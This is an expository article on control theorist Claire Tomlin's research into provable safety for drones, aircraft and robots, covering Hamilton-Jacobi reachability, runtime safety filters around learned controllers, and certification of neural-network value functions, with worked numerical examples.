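# Claire Tomlin on safe autonomy and the verification of learned systems

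## Tomlin's public record and what she means by a safety guarantee

Claire Tomlin is a control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, who develops methods for proving that aircraft, drones and robots will stay out of danger. Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Tomlin received her doctorate from Berkeley in 1998, taught at Stanford from 1998 to 2007 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005. Much of her work concerns air traffic and drones. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' member profile, *Claire J. Tomlin*, she was the first to develop protocols by which drones keep themselves apart. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gave her its 2024 Mildred Dresselhaus Medal for "foundational work in the design and verification of cyber-physical systems", which are machines in which software runs physical equipment. When she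 gave the lecture *Safe Learning in Autonomy* at UC San Diego in May 2025, she was the James and Katherine Lau Professor at Berkeley and chair of its department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

Tomlin originally developed her methods for systems that engineers had designed part by part. Many newer machines contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than explicit design. She calls her work on such machines "safe learning". It aims to let a system improve from data while a proof of its safety continues to hold.

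### Slides, abstracts and one transcript

Tomlin's general remarks about guarantees come mostly from talks, and her slides from research meetings are the most technical. *High Confidence Learning and Adaptive Systems for CPS* (Tomlin, August 2017) set out the approach (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems). She presented nearly the same slides that November as *Safe Learning in Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Tomlin, 2017). A deck on drone traffic followed in February 2018. The latest deck is *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, February 2025). Its title page lists six people before Tomlin, so the wording is the group's and not hers alone.

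It is easier to find the dates of Tomlin's lectures than her exact words. She spoke at a White House workshop on safety and control for AI in June 2016, according to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). She later spoke at Carnegie Mellon's robotics seminar in October 2018, Purdue in January 2021, Vanderbilt in March 2021, the University of Pennsylvania and the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, and Princeton in April 2024. She also gave the Karp Distinguished Lecture at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley; Class Central's *Safe Learning in Robotics* has an outline of the video. For most of the other lectures, the public text is an abstract written in the first person plural. Other people wrote the profiles, the press notices and the description of her sixteen-minute podcast interview of June 2024, SHIFT's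 *Minimizing the Risk of Mid-Air Collisions* (2024).

Tomlin's unscripted remarks are rarer. She was a panelist at an online seminar, Robotics Today, apparently in the summer of 2020, after a talk by Naira Hovakimyan, a specialist in adaptive control at the University of Illinois. A transcript without speaker labels is on the website of signNow, a document-signing vendor, on a page titled *Industry sign banking nevada emergency contact form safe*. Tomlin mostly asked questions, but she gave an opinion in one exchange. She asked whether model-free learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error without an explicit model of the system, has any place in safety-critical control. Hovakimyan thought it had none. The reply, "I don't agree with you. That's why I'm asking you," must be Tomlin's, since only the questioner could have said it.

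### What changed between 2018 and 2023

The abstract for Tomlin's *RI Seminar*, a 2018 talk at Carnegie Mellon, starts from the premise that guarantees "that specifications are satisfied throughout the learning process are paramount". Payne (2018), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, posted the same text on the news site Robohub with a link to the video. Five years later, Tomlin reused the premise in her abstract for *Safe Learning in Control* at ICML, changing only "specifications" to "constraints". Because the guarantee must hold throughout learning, a robot that crashes during training does not meet it, even if it ends up with a safe controller.

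The method also stays the same. It builds the controller from reachable sets using optimal control and game theory, then combines it with learning to improve performance while maintaining safety. The 2023 version adds the aim to "move towards safe robot control" when the models of the robot's motion and its surroundings are themselves learned, and lists a discussion of "different interaction models with other agents". The abstract that GRASP Lab, Penn's robotics group, published for the same summer also includes the implications of "model vs. learning-based predictions", which Tomlin (2024) kept in *Safe Learning in Control* for Princeton.

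Tomlin's work involved other agents from the start, since avoiding a collision with another aircraft means accounting for another agent, and the 2018 talk already included demonstrations of motion planning around people. The treatment of models changed more deeply. Tomlin's 2017 slides ended with a list of research challenges that included "Models of unknown environments". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Tomlin, 2021) kept most of the 2018 abstract but added demonstrations of robots navigating in places unknown to them beforehand. An undated UC Irvine abstract with the same title includes learned models but not interaction models, so it probably falls between the 2021 and 2023 abstracts. Learning served to improve performance in the 2018 abstract, but by 2023 the model on which the proof rests could itself come from data. The phrase "move towards" suggests that Tomlin was describing a direction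 of work rather than a finished result.

### Safety as a game against the disturbance

The guarantee starts from a model with three parts. The state, x, is the list of numbers that describe the system at a given moment. The control, u, is whatever the controller chooses. The disturbance, d, is any influence the controller does not choose, such as wind, model error or another vehicle's moves. *Provably Correct Learning*, a set of slides by Akametalu (2017), one of Tomlin's doctoral students, applies this model to a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving up and down. The state is its height and vertical speed, and the control is thrust. The disturbance covers an uncertain payload, the change in lift close to the ground, and nonlinear effects missing from the model. The analysis needs only a bound on the size of the disturbance, not its value at each moment.

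The next step is to define a region to avoid, such as all states in which two aircraft are too close. The reachable set here contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system into that region within a given time, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set, from which some control keeps the system out of the region whatever the allowed disturbance does. Mathematically, this is a two-player game in which the controller maximises the smallest margin of safety along the path and the disturbance minimises it. The usual formulation gives the disturbance a small advantage by letting it respond to the control applied at the same instant.

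A flight test played out the game with real aircraft. According to Vanderbilt University's *MacArthur Fellow, Berkeley engineer to deliver March 17 Hall Lecture* (2021), a Boeing T-33 test aircraft flew close to an F-15 whose pilot flew "blunders" into its path, and the T-33 used Tomlin's algorithm to avoid a collision. The test covered only some hostile manoeuvres, so the claim of safety against all of them has to come from the mathematics.

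The basic version of the guarantee does not use probabilities. A sequence of gusts that would occur once in a billion flights counts as much as an ordinary one, as long as each gust is within the bound. In her 2017 slides, Tomlin attributes safety to "a nominal model with error bounds" and to reachable sets that ensure safety in the worst case, and she lists "risk models" only among the research challenges.

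### The equation on the 2025 slide

To find the safe set, Choi and colleagues solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation that also occurs in classical mechanics:

min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + H(x,∇V) } = 0, with V(x,0) = l(x)

The function l(x) measures the present margin, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative inside the forbidden region. The value function V(x,t) is the smallest margin the system will have from time t to the end of the period if the controller acts optimally. The period ends at t = 0, so V(x,−5) covers the next five seconds, and V(x,0) is just the present margin, l(x).

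The minimum of the two terms is zero, so neither term can be negative and at least one must be zero. Because l(x) − V(x,t) cannot be negative, V(x,t) never exceeds l(x), the system's current safety margin. When this term is zero, the margin is at its lowest at the current moment.

In the other term, H is the Hamiltonian, given on the slide as the maximum of ∇V · f(x,u) over all available controls u. Here f(x,u) is the velocity of the state and ∇V is the list of slopes of V, so their product is the rate at which the system's motion raises or lowers V. When ∂V/∂t + H is zero, V stays constant along the best path. This happens when the worst moment lies ahead, because the margin at that moment is already settled and good control only keeps it from shrinking.

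The slide's Hamiltonian includes only the control. A disturbance appears in the second half of the deck, which covers neural networks that approximate a value function. In the full game, H becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over d of ∇V · f(x,u,d). With or without a disturbance, the safe set is the set of states where V is at least zero. The slide labels this set "maximal" because an exact solution includes every state from which safety is possible.

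V also works as a safety certificate, a mathematical object that proves a safety claim under stated assumptions. Finding V may take a large computation, but checking a proposed V can be much easier and does not depend on the method used to find it.

### A braking car

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If a disturbance, such as a slope or a wet surface, reduces that braking by up to 2 m/s², the car has only 6 m/s² in the worst case and needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

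The state is the gap to the wall, p, and the speed, v. With l = p, the value function over a period long enough for the car to stop is V = p − v²/12, which satisfies the equation. The first term, l − V, equals v²/12, which is never negative. The second term depends on the slopes of V, which are 1 in p and −v/6 in v. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u − d, so V changes at the rate −v + (v/6)(u − d). Under full braking against the full disturbance, u − d equals 6 and this rate is zero. V no longer depends on t, so the second term is also zero.

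At 20 m/s and 34 m from the wall, V is about 0.7 m, so the car is in the safe set. At the same speed and 30 m from the wall, V is −3.3 m, so the car is outside it. A calculation that ignored the disturbance would have given a margin of 5 m at that distance.

The certificate for the car at 34 m is correct, and the car can still hit the wall in several ways:

- The bound is wrong. If the road takes away 3 m/s² and not 2, the car needs 40 m and reaches the wall at about 7.7 m/s.
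- The model is wrong. It lets the brakes act at once. A delay of half a second uses up 10 m before any braking begins.
- The state is wrong. If the sensor reads 34 m when the gap is 32 m, the worst allowed disturbance brings the car to the wall at 4 m/s.

Each of these cases breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, so none of them refutes it. An engineer can recover some of the protection by making the assumptions cover more cases. If the distance reading may be off by up to 2 m and the speed reading by up to 1 m/s, the car should start braking at 38.8 m. But someone then has to justify those bounds on the sensor error too.

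Tomlin raised this problem in the 2020 seminar. According to signNow's transcript, she asked Hovakimyan about a controller with carefully derived bounds that suddenly encounters an unknown environment, where the uncertainties "just violate those restrictions". She called this the dichotomy "we're faced with" and connected it with perception and learning. Hovakimyan mainly discussed the engineering, saying it had taken six months to find an architecture in which learning and adaptive control worked together. Her reply describes a way to build such systems but leaves open what a guarantee is worth once its assumptions have failed.

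### Over-approximations and conservatism

Few systems have a value function that can be written in one line. When the exact reachable set can't be computed, an engineer can compute a larger set that certainly contains it. One of Tomlin's 2017 slides is headed "Overapproximations as certificates" (misspelled on the slide). The standard argument behind such a heading is that if the larger set contains every state from which a collision might be unavoidable, any state outside it is safe. A state inside it may be dangerous, or may be included only because the approximation is crude.

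A crude rule for the braking car is "stay 33.3 m from the wall at any speed up to 20 m/s". This rule is sound, but at 10 m/s the car needs only 8.3 m even in the worst case, so the rule keeps it 25 m farther away than necessary. This is conservatism, the loss of performance that comes from treating some safe states or actions as unsafe. A large disturbance bound also reduces performance, even when the computation is exact. With a gap of 25 m, the car may drive at 20 m/s if nothing can weaken its brakes, but only at 17.3 m/s if something might.

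However, worst-case analysis does not always make a system more cautious than current practice, because rules of thumb have their own safety margins, which nobody has calculated. Tomlin's method also yielded a minimum safe distance between Scania trucks driving in close convoy to save fuel, and Vanderbilt University reports that this automation could let them drive significantly closer than they do today.

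The next heading in the 2017 deck is "Learning can reduce conservatism". In the example, if measurements show a loss of braking of at most 1 m/s², the required gap falls from 33.3 m to 28.6 m. However, the proof then depends on the measurements being representative of future roads. In Tomlin's 2017 quadrotor experiment, the system shrank the safe set when its model turned out to be wrong in flight.

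Choi and colleagues use data more cautiously. They replace the true Hamiltonian with one built from recorded trajectories and guaranteed never to exceed it. In a simple version, suppose the system once moved with velocity v₁ near the state x, and a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary implies that the same control at x would give a velocity within r₁ of v₁. That control can then raise V at a rate of at least ∇V · v₁ − r₁|∇V|. The largest of these bounds over all recorded points is a lower bound on the true Hamiltonian. Underestimating the Hamiltonian underestimates the safe set, so every state the method certifies is safe. More data can only enlarge the certified region. The slides show this method applied to an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, with a plot of safe combinations of airspeed and flight-path angle between hover and cruise. The limit on how fast the dynamics vary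 is still an assumption and must come from a source other than the recorded points.

The worst-case approach is harder to apply to people than to wind. An oncoming driver on a two-lane road could always swerve across the line, so if the disturbance includes every movement the other car can physically make, almost no state on the road is safe. The analyst has to restrict what the other driver may do. Class Central's outline of the Simons lecture lists a "noisily rational" model of people, which treats them as likely but not certain to act in line with their goals, and a Bayesian estimate of how far to trust that model. Using such a model makes driving possible again, but it changes the safety claim from "no allowed action causes a collision" to "a collision is unlikely if the model of people is right".

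### The limit on dimensions

The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is to lay a grid over the states and compute V at each point. With 100 points along each axis, each added dimension multiplies the memory needed by 100. The braking car's two dimensions need 10,000 values. Four dimensions need 100 million, which at eight bytes each is under a gigabyte. Six need a trillion values, or 8 terabytes, and ten would need 800 million terabytes. Coarser grids reduce the memory needed but are less accurate, and exact computation still becomes impractical after about five or six dimensions. A single rigid aircraft has twelve, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate.

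Control theorists call this the curse of dimensionality, and it can undermine the guarantee in another way. In the talk *Safe Real-World Autonomy in Uncertain and Unstructured Environments*, Herbert, a UC San Diego researcher who had worked on the problem with Tomlin, points out that traditional safety analyses struggle with realistic models, so they are limited to simpler, less accurate ones. A guarantee computed exactly for an inaccurate model may not hold for the real system, as with the half-second brake delay.

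Tomlin's 2017 slides list the remedies. Engineers can use roads, highways and protocols to limit which encounters can occur. They can also approximate sets by simple shapes such as ellipsoids and polyhedra, exploit mathematical structure, or decompose a large system into small ones. Jaime Fernández Fisac, then a student of Tomlin's, discusses decomposition in *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac* (Nash, 2019). In an example from the Simons lecture, a ten-dimensional vehicle follows a path from a three-dimensional planner. The engineer computes in advance how far the vehicle can stray from such a path and has the planner keep at least that distance from every obstacle. The planner stays fast, but it sometimes keeps the vehicle farther from obstacles than necessary.

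The last entry on the 2017 list is machine learning, which replaces the grid with a function fitted to samples. It has become the most actively pursued of these remedies, but it does not remove the difficulty in general. Tu (2025), in *Challenges in Learning Behavior Certificates from Data*, uses known lower bounds on optimisation without derivatives to derive a computational curse of dimensionality for certificates learned from data. Such bounds concern the hardest cases, and the problem may be much easier for a particular aircraft, but that has to be shown for each one.

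## Runtime safety monitors and learning inside a safe set

An engineer can compute a value function before a flight and use it during the flight to decide which controller to use. Tomlin's November 2017 slides are based on this idea. One slide shows a neural network trained separately on a wavy path and on turning, which then had to fly a quadrotor through both at once. The next, headed "… but stay safe while learning", attributes safety to the error bounds and reachable sets of the worst-case analysis, and performance to online learning, which updates the model, and to a cost function used to choose the control action within the safe set.

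With this split, the safety proof covers only the safe set and the control that keeps the system inside it, so it holds even when the learned controller is untrained or still changing. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calls this property modularity. Tomlin is the last of its six authors, and the quadrotor experiment on her slides comes from the paper.

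### How the monitor takes control

A runtime safety monitor joins the two halves. In its basic form it repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Estimate the state x from the sensors.
2. Look up the margin V(x).
3. If V(x) is positive, pass on whatever the learned controller proposes.
4. If V(x) is zero or less, discard the proposal and apply the safe control.

The safe control is the u that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian, which means it raises the margin fastest against the worst disturbance. For the braking car, this is full braking. A milder action would sometimes be enough, since any control that stops V from falling keeps the system in the safe set. Fisac and colleagues chose the strongest control because it gains the most margin if the model is somewhat wrong.

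The monitor can leave the learned controller alone inside the safe set because a continuous path can only exit the set by crossing its boundary. But a computer updates its commands at intervals. If the interval is 0.1 s, a car at a steady 20 m/s covers 2 m between updates, so it can be just outside the 33.3 m boundary at one update and well past it at the next. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, makes the monitor act one time step earlier, at any state from which the worst control and the worst disturbance together could take the system into the unsafe region before the next update. For a car that can only hold its speed or brake, the switch moves to about 35.3 m. In Borquez's simulation of a small wheeled robot, the robot hit an obstacle when the monitor used the ordinary boundary but not when it used the enlarged one.

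A monitor can also just sound an alarm, but then safety depends on how someone reacts. A driver who needs 1.5 s to respond covers another 30 m at 20 m/s, so the alarm has to sound 63.3 m from the wall. Some earlier learning experiments relied on people in this way. Fisac and colleagues mention autonomous helicopters with a trained pilot ready to take over, and note that such handovers are a known cause of accidents. Tomlin's slides list "Operation-time safety monitors" in a diagram about assurance without specifying whether they warn or override, though the monitor on her quadrotor overrides.

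Control theorists call a monitor that overrides the controller a safety filter. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes three main designs, which differ in when they do the hard computation. A reachability filter like Tomlin's computes the largest safe set in advance, which takes a lot of computation, but checking the set during operation takes little. A control barrier function marks out a safe set that is usually smaller, and the filter alters each proposed action just enough to keep the function's value from falling too fast. These functions take less computation to obtain but are hard to construct for nonlinear systems. A predictive safety filter plans a short backup route into a small region known to be safe, without computing the largest safe set, so it does most of its computing during operation.

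### A quadrotor that starts with no skill

Fisac and colleagues tested the monitor on a quadrotor that learned to fly up and down. An on-board controller kept it steady sideways, and motion-capture cameras measured its state. The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The model allowed for an unknown acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor's task was to alternate quickly between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m.

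The learned controller used policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller's settings in whatever direction improves its results. The quadrotor started in mid-air with all of these settings at zero. Tomlin's slide gives the outcome in captions: the quadrotor "drops", "…but the safe controller steps in", "Soon, it starts experimenting" and "After about 1 minute, it can roughly track the trajectory". According to the paper, the monitor commanded full thrust when the falling vehicle reached the boundary of the safe set, and the vehicle came to a hover a small distance above the ground. For the next few seconds, control switched rapidly between the safe and learned controllers. At about 40 s the learned controller made the vehicle climb towards its path. By 60 s the vehicle was roughly following the path, with the monitor stepping in only during the fast descents, and it never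 crashed.

This flight is good evidence for the division of labour, because a controller that could not fly at all did not crash the vehicle. It is weaker evidence about the error bound, which stayed fixed during the flight and happened to be wide enough. The paper also describes only individual flights and gives no failure rate over many repetitions.

### Checking the guarantee in flight

The braking car shows what happens when the bound is too narrow. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, it is already inside the 33.3 m boundary, so the monitor brakes. If data lower the bound on lost braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², the boundary moves to 28.6 m and the monitor returns control to the learned controller. But if the road actually reduces braking by 3 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so both boundaries are too close to the wall. A car that continues at 20 m/s to the 28.6 m boundary and then brakes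 fully hits the wall at about 10.7 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured this effect for a simulated car near the limit of its grip. Their monitor, whose value function is a neural network, takes the road's friction coefficient as an input. The true value was 0.92, and errors of up to about 0.1 did no harm. The car left the track in 43% of trials when the assumed value was 0.2 too high, and in roughly 90% when it was 0.3 too high. When the assumed value was 0.2 too low, the car left the track in 40% of trials. A lower friction coefficient gives the monitor a different model, and corrections suited to a slippery road can push a car with good grip off the track. A more pessimistic disturbance bound, by contrast, only makes the braking car stop sooner,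 because the wider bound still includes the true disturbance.

In her 2017 slides, Tomlin calls her approach "Online Safety Guarantee Validation". The system measures the disturbance and uses the measurements to compute a Bayesian posterior probability for the "existence of a usable level set". If the probability is low, the system enlarges the unsafe set, which shrinks the safe one. It also updates its model of the disturbance.

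A level set contains all the states with the same value of V, like a contour line on a map. Fisac and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the error bound holds along one whole contour between the present state and the edge of the safe set, even if it is wrong elsewhere. To leave the safe set, the system would have to cross that contour, and the safe control can stop it there. The posterior is the probability that at least one such contour exists.

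The quadrotor's computer measures the disturbance by subtracting the acceleration its model predicts from the acceleration it observes. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats nearby states as having similar disturbances, turns these scattered measurements into an estimate with an error range for every state. The 95% range at each state becomes the new disturbance bound. Learning is thus used for safety as well as performance, and the paper calls the relation between the two "reciprocal". The guarantee becomes probabilistic, because the worst-case proof now relies on a bound that is only probably right.

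The slides outline a check that computes the probability for a whole contour, which is slow because the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 points together. The published flights therefore used a faster but weaker test of whether the disturbance at the current state is likely to be within its bound. Confidence that it is starts at 95%. If new measurements shift the estimate by one standard deviation and the uncertainty stays the same, confidence falls to 83%, and a shift of two lowers it to 48%. When confidence drops below a chosen threshold, the monitor takes over, even in the middle of the safe set. The test gives no assurance about states further ahead, and the paper describes it as a "useful heuristic effort".

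In one of these flights, the quadrotor began with the same 1.5 m/s² bound and a hand-tuned controller. After 10 s it had enough data for a first learned model, and computing the new safe set took about 2 s. The new set was too large, and the vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound. The monitor repeatedly kept it away from the ground. A model built from 20 s of data gave a set between the first two in size, and the vehicle resumed following its path.

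In another flight, the team switched on a fan near the ground after about 45 s. The quadrotor hit the ground several times with validation turned off, but with validation on it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the disturbed air.

Online validation helps only when a fault becomes measurable while there is still room to respond. The fan was a fairly easy test because its effect grew as the vehicle descended, which gave some warning. The braking car may get no warning, because its loss of braking shows up only when it brakes, and a controller that first brakes at 28.6 m detects the loss too late. A short brake test at 60 m would reveal the problem in time, unless the bad patch of road is right in front of the wall.

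Faster computing could let a safety monitor use the newest disturbance bound at every step, instead of relying on an old one for seconds of flight. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute the unsafe set for a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 ms on a workstation graphics card, and for a four-dimensional one in 16 ms on a grid of about a million points. Bayen had worked with Tomlin on the original theory. A wrong bound would still produce a wrong set, and the method handles at most four dimensions.

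### Objections to overriding

One complaint is that overriding is abrupt. For example, the quadrotor switched rapidly back and forth between controllers, which Fisac and colleagues call "chattering". Sahin and colleagues also put their filter on a full-size car and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session, but near them the filter often steered in the opposite direction from the driver.

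The filter acts abruptly because engineers want to avoid making it too conservative. A filter that never let V fall would interfere constantly, so they usually let it act only near the boundary, as Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. A compromise is to let V fall, but more slowly as it nears zero. Sahin and colleagues require V after a short time Δt to be at least (1 − γΔt) times its current value, with γ = 3 per second. Under this rule, the car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking 40 m from the wall, where its margin is 6.7 m. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s when the margin has halved, it must be slowing at 3 m/s², and at zero margin it needs the full 6 m/s². The ride is smoother, but the filter starts to interfere 6.7 m earlier than one that acts only at zero margin.

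Overriding the learned controller can also impair its learning. Fisac and colleagues report that the monitor slowed the quadrotor's progress, because data gathered while the safe controller is flying reveal little about the learned controller. Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study a related problem called action aliasing, in which a filter turns several proposals into the same safe action and the learner cannot tell which proposal was better. If the learner treats the filter as part of its own policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), it may get no signal about how to improve. *CBF-RL* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, adds that the policy may never learn the constraint, in which case the filter has to stay on permanently. It proposes filtering actions during training and also rewarding safe behaviour.

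In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), including Fisac, by then at Princeton, reply with a proof that a perfect safety filter does not lower the best result a safe policy can achieve. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so every action the learner chooses has a safe effect. The filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the learner cannot score higher than that policy. A learning algorithm that would normally converge still does so with the filter in place.

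They tested this on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and it allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods did. With either filter, the final scores matched or beat those of the unfiltered methods.

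The theorem counters the claim that filtering must lower final performance. It does not cover the speed of learning, so it is consistent with the quadrotor's slow start. It also assumes a fixed filter that uses the exact largest safe set. Tomlin's online validation, however, changes the filter during learning, and a conservative safe set can exclude the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues accept that the policy never learns the constraint, and they keep the filter on after training. *FAITH* (2026) takes a similar approach for high-dimensional systems. Its task reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to the filter's interventions by training through it.

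In recent work from Tomlin's group, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to move objects into set positions without dropping them. Their filter adds a learned correction to every action instead of switching controllers, and unlike the 2017 monitor, it has no proof of safety. Across 1,200 attempts on the real hand with motion capture, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. In a simulated comparison with a rubber duck, the hand reached 91.3% of goals with this filter and 79.3% with one that switched abruptly, which also dropped the duck more often. Chuang and colleagues suggest that many drops come without warning, so a filter that has to predict danger before it acts will miss them. The switching filter used a learned approximation of the value function,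 so the result is not evidence against a monitor with an exact one. The correcting filter also made the hand do worse on tasks unlike those in the filter's training. For example, the hand stood the duck upright in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and in 3 of 10 with it.

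## What can be proved about neural-network components

Engineers who say they have verified a neural network may have proved any of three claims. The first is an output bound, which limits what the network can return for a given range of inputs. The second is a closed-loop claim, that the whole machine stays safe while the network helps control it. The third is a certificate claim, that a network used as a value function never assigns a safe value to an unsafe state.

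The slides for Stanford University's *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* use aircraft collision avoidance to illustrate the gap between output bounds and closed-loop claims. One rule for the network is that the aircraft should always descend if an intruder is above it and both are in level flight, while the system as a whole must avoid collisions. A network can occasionally break the descent rule without causing a collision, and following the rule every time is not enough if the aircraft descends too slowly. Many of the first papers on verifying networks analysed them in isolation, according to the abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' talk *Verification for Learning and Learning for Verification* (2026).

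Certificates need their own proof, as the braking car example shows. At 20 m/s and 32 m from the wall, the car's true margin is −1.3 m. A network that returns 0.5 m there is off by only 1.8 m, but it puts an unsafe state inside the safe set.

The constraints in Tomlin's 2024 abstract apply to the system's behaviour during learning, so they belong to the closed-loop claim. Her February 2025 talk, *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, is about the certificate. Changliu Liu, a roboticist, posed the problem in an abstract posted by Carnegie Mellon University: "how do we certify a neural certificate?" The talk's slides, by Choi and colleagues, present two methods. Neither proves a network correct, although the talk's title might suggest it.

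### Safe sets from flight data

The first half of the talk, which uses no neural network, covers the lower bound on the Hamiltonian that Choi and colleagues build from recorded flights. This bound yields a safe set that is never too large.

The bound weakens with distance from the recorded state. Suppose a recorded control raised V by 0.5 per second, V has a slope of 1, and the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of 2, meaning that it changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between states. At a distance of 0.1, the same control still raises V by at least 0.3 per second. At a distance of 0.3, the bound is −0.1 per second, so it no longer guarantees that the control keeps V from falling.

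Choi, Strong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated XV-15 in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025). The XV-15 is a NASA, Army and Bell aircraft whose rotors tilt forward for cruise. It stands in for newer electric designs, which go through the same difficult transition from hover. The state consisted of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. The flight path had to stay within 15° of level, and the minimum airspeed rose from 5 m/s near hover to 50 m/s in cruise.

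The procedure resembles a flight-test programme, in which pilots gradually widen a new aircraft's permitted range of flight. The algorithm begins with a narrow corridor of steady flight where a conventional backup controller can hold the aircraft. It flies 50 one-second trajectories, computes a larger safe set from the data, and then repeats the process with 20 trajectories per round. Outside the corridor, the aircraft uses randomised controls until it nears the edge of the current safe set, where a safe control takes over. After 20 rounds, the certified set covered 51.6% of the volume of the true safe set, and no flight had broken a constraint.

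The method misses half of the true set because it has no model. Choi and colleagues could measure this gap only because they had a simulator from which to compute the true set. They still solved the equation on a grid, with about 965,000 points for three dimensions, and each round took about 40 minutes on one graphics card.

The paper allows engineers to estimate the Lipschitz constant from the same dataset. Even with noise-free data, the steepest change in a sample is at most the true maximum, so the estimate can be too low, which makes the certificate unsound. If the true constant in the example were 6 instead of 2, the control could lower V at a distance of only 0.1. For the XV-15, the team estimated the constants from existing flight data.

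Choi and colleagues mention learning-enabled components among the possible sources of uncertain dynamics. In principle, an engineer could treat a neural network as part of the unknown system and obtain a closed-loop guarantee without examining the network's weights. The engineer would still have to bound how sharply the motion of the whole system, including the network, can change from one state to the next.

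### Certifying a policy after training

The second half of the talk does involve neural networks, which are used for systems with too many dimensions for a grid. It is based on *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024), with Tomlin as last author. The task is to reach a target region without breaking a constraint on the way. One network outputs controls, another outputs disturbances, and a third estimates the value of the resulting game. Li and colleagues train all three by reinforcement learning.

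The usual value function for such tasks can jump. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the control can pull the state to the target only from below 0.5, and the value drops abruptly at 0.5. Because networks fit smooth functions more easily, Li and colleagues multiply the margin at step t by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the safe set stays the same. The value function no longer jumps if γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1. The equation used in training also has only one solution.

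Too strong a discount is also a problem, because it can make later margins disappear in numerical error. With γ = 0.5, a margin of 1 at step 30 counts as about a billionth, compared with 0.21 at γ = 0.95, the value Li and colleagues settled on.

Training often stops short of the exact solution, so the certification step uses only the policy and not the learned value function. It simulates the policy from a sample state, without disturbance, and records the margin. In the simplest version, suppose the margin is 0.30, its Lipschitz constant is 2 and the neighbourhood around the sample has a radius of 0.1. The margin anywhere in the neighbourhood is then at least 0.30 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.10, which certifies every state in it. If the sample's margin were 0.15, the lower bound would be −0.05 and the neighbourhood would not be certified, though every state in it may be safe.

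The bound in the paper is stricter, because states that start close together can drift apart. After t steps, every possible state lies within this distance of the simulated path:

Δₜ = Lₓᵗ εₓ + (1 + Lₓ + … + Lₓᵗ⁻¹) L_d ε_d

Here εₓ is the starting radius and ε_d is the bound on the disturbance. Lₓ and L_d are the Lipschitz constants of one step of the dynamics with respect to the state and the disturbance. The deduction at step t is the margin's Lipschitz constant times Δₜ. If Lₓ is 1.05 and the disturbance adds at most 0.01 per step, a radius of 0.1 grows to 0.42 after 15 steps and the deduction rises from 0.20 to 0.85. A margin of 0.30 would no longer be enough at that step. The method can certify the neighbourhood only if the target margin is still positive after its deduction at some step, and the constraint margins are positive after theirs at every step up to then.

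The other certification method solves second-order cone programs, which are optimisation problems whose true minimum a solver can find efficiently. It encloses the possible states between linear bounds on the dynamics and computes the smallest margin in that region. This is slower than the Lipschitz calculation but can be less conservative. Both methods ran at 10 Hz in the paper's examples, and the computation they require grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of dimensions.

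Both methods certify the fixed sequence of controls that the policy chose in the undisturbed simulation. A certified sequence takes every state in the neighbourhood safely to the target under any allowed disturbance. If the network chooses a poor sequence, the only consequence is that the sequence is not certified. The theorem does not cover the policy running in feedback, because the policy would choose different controls as soon as a gust moved the vehicle. To keep the guarantee, the vehicle has to follow the certified sequence until it has a new one.

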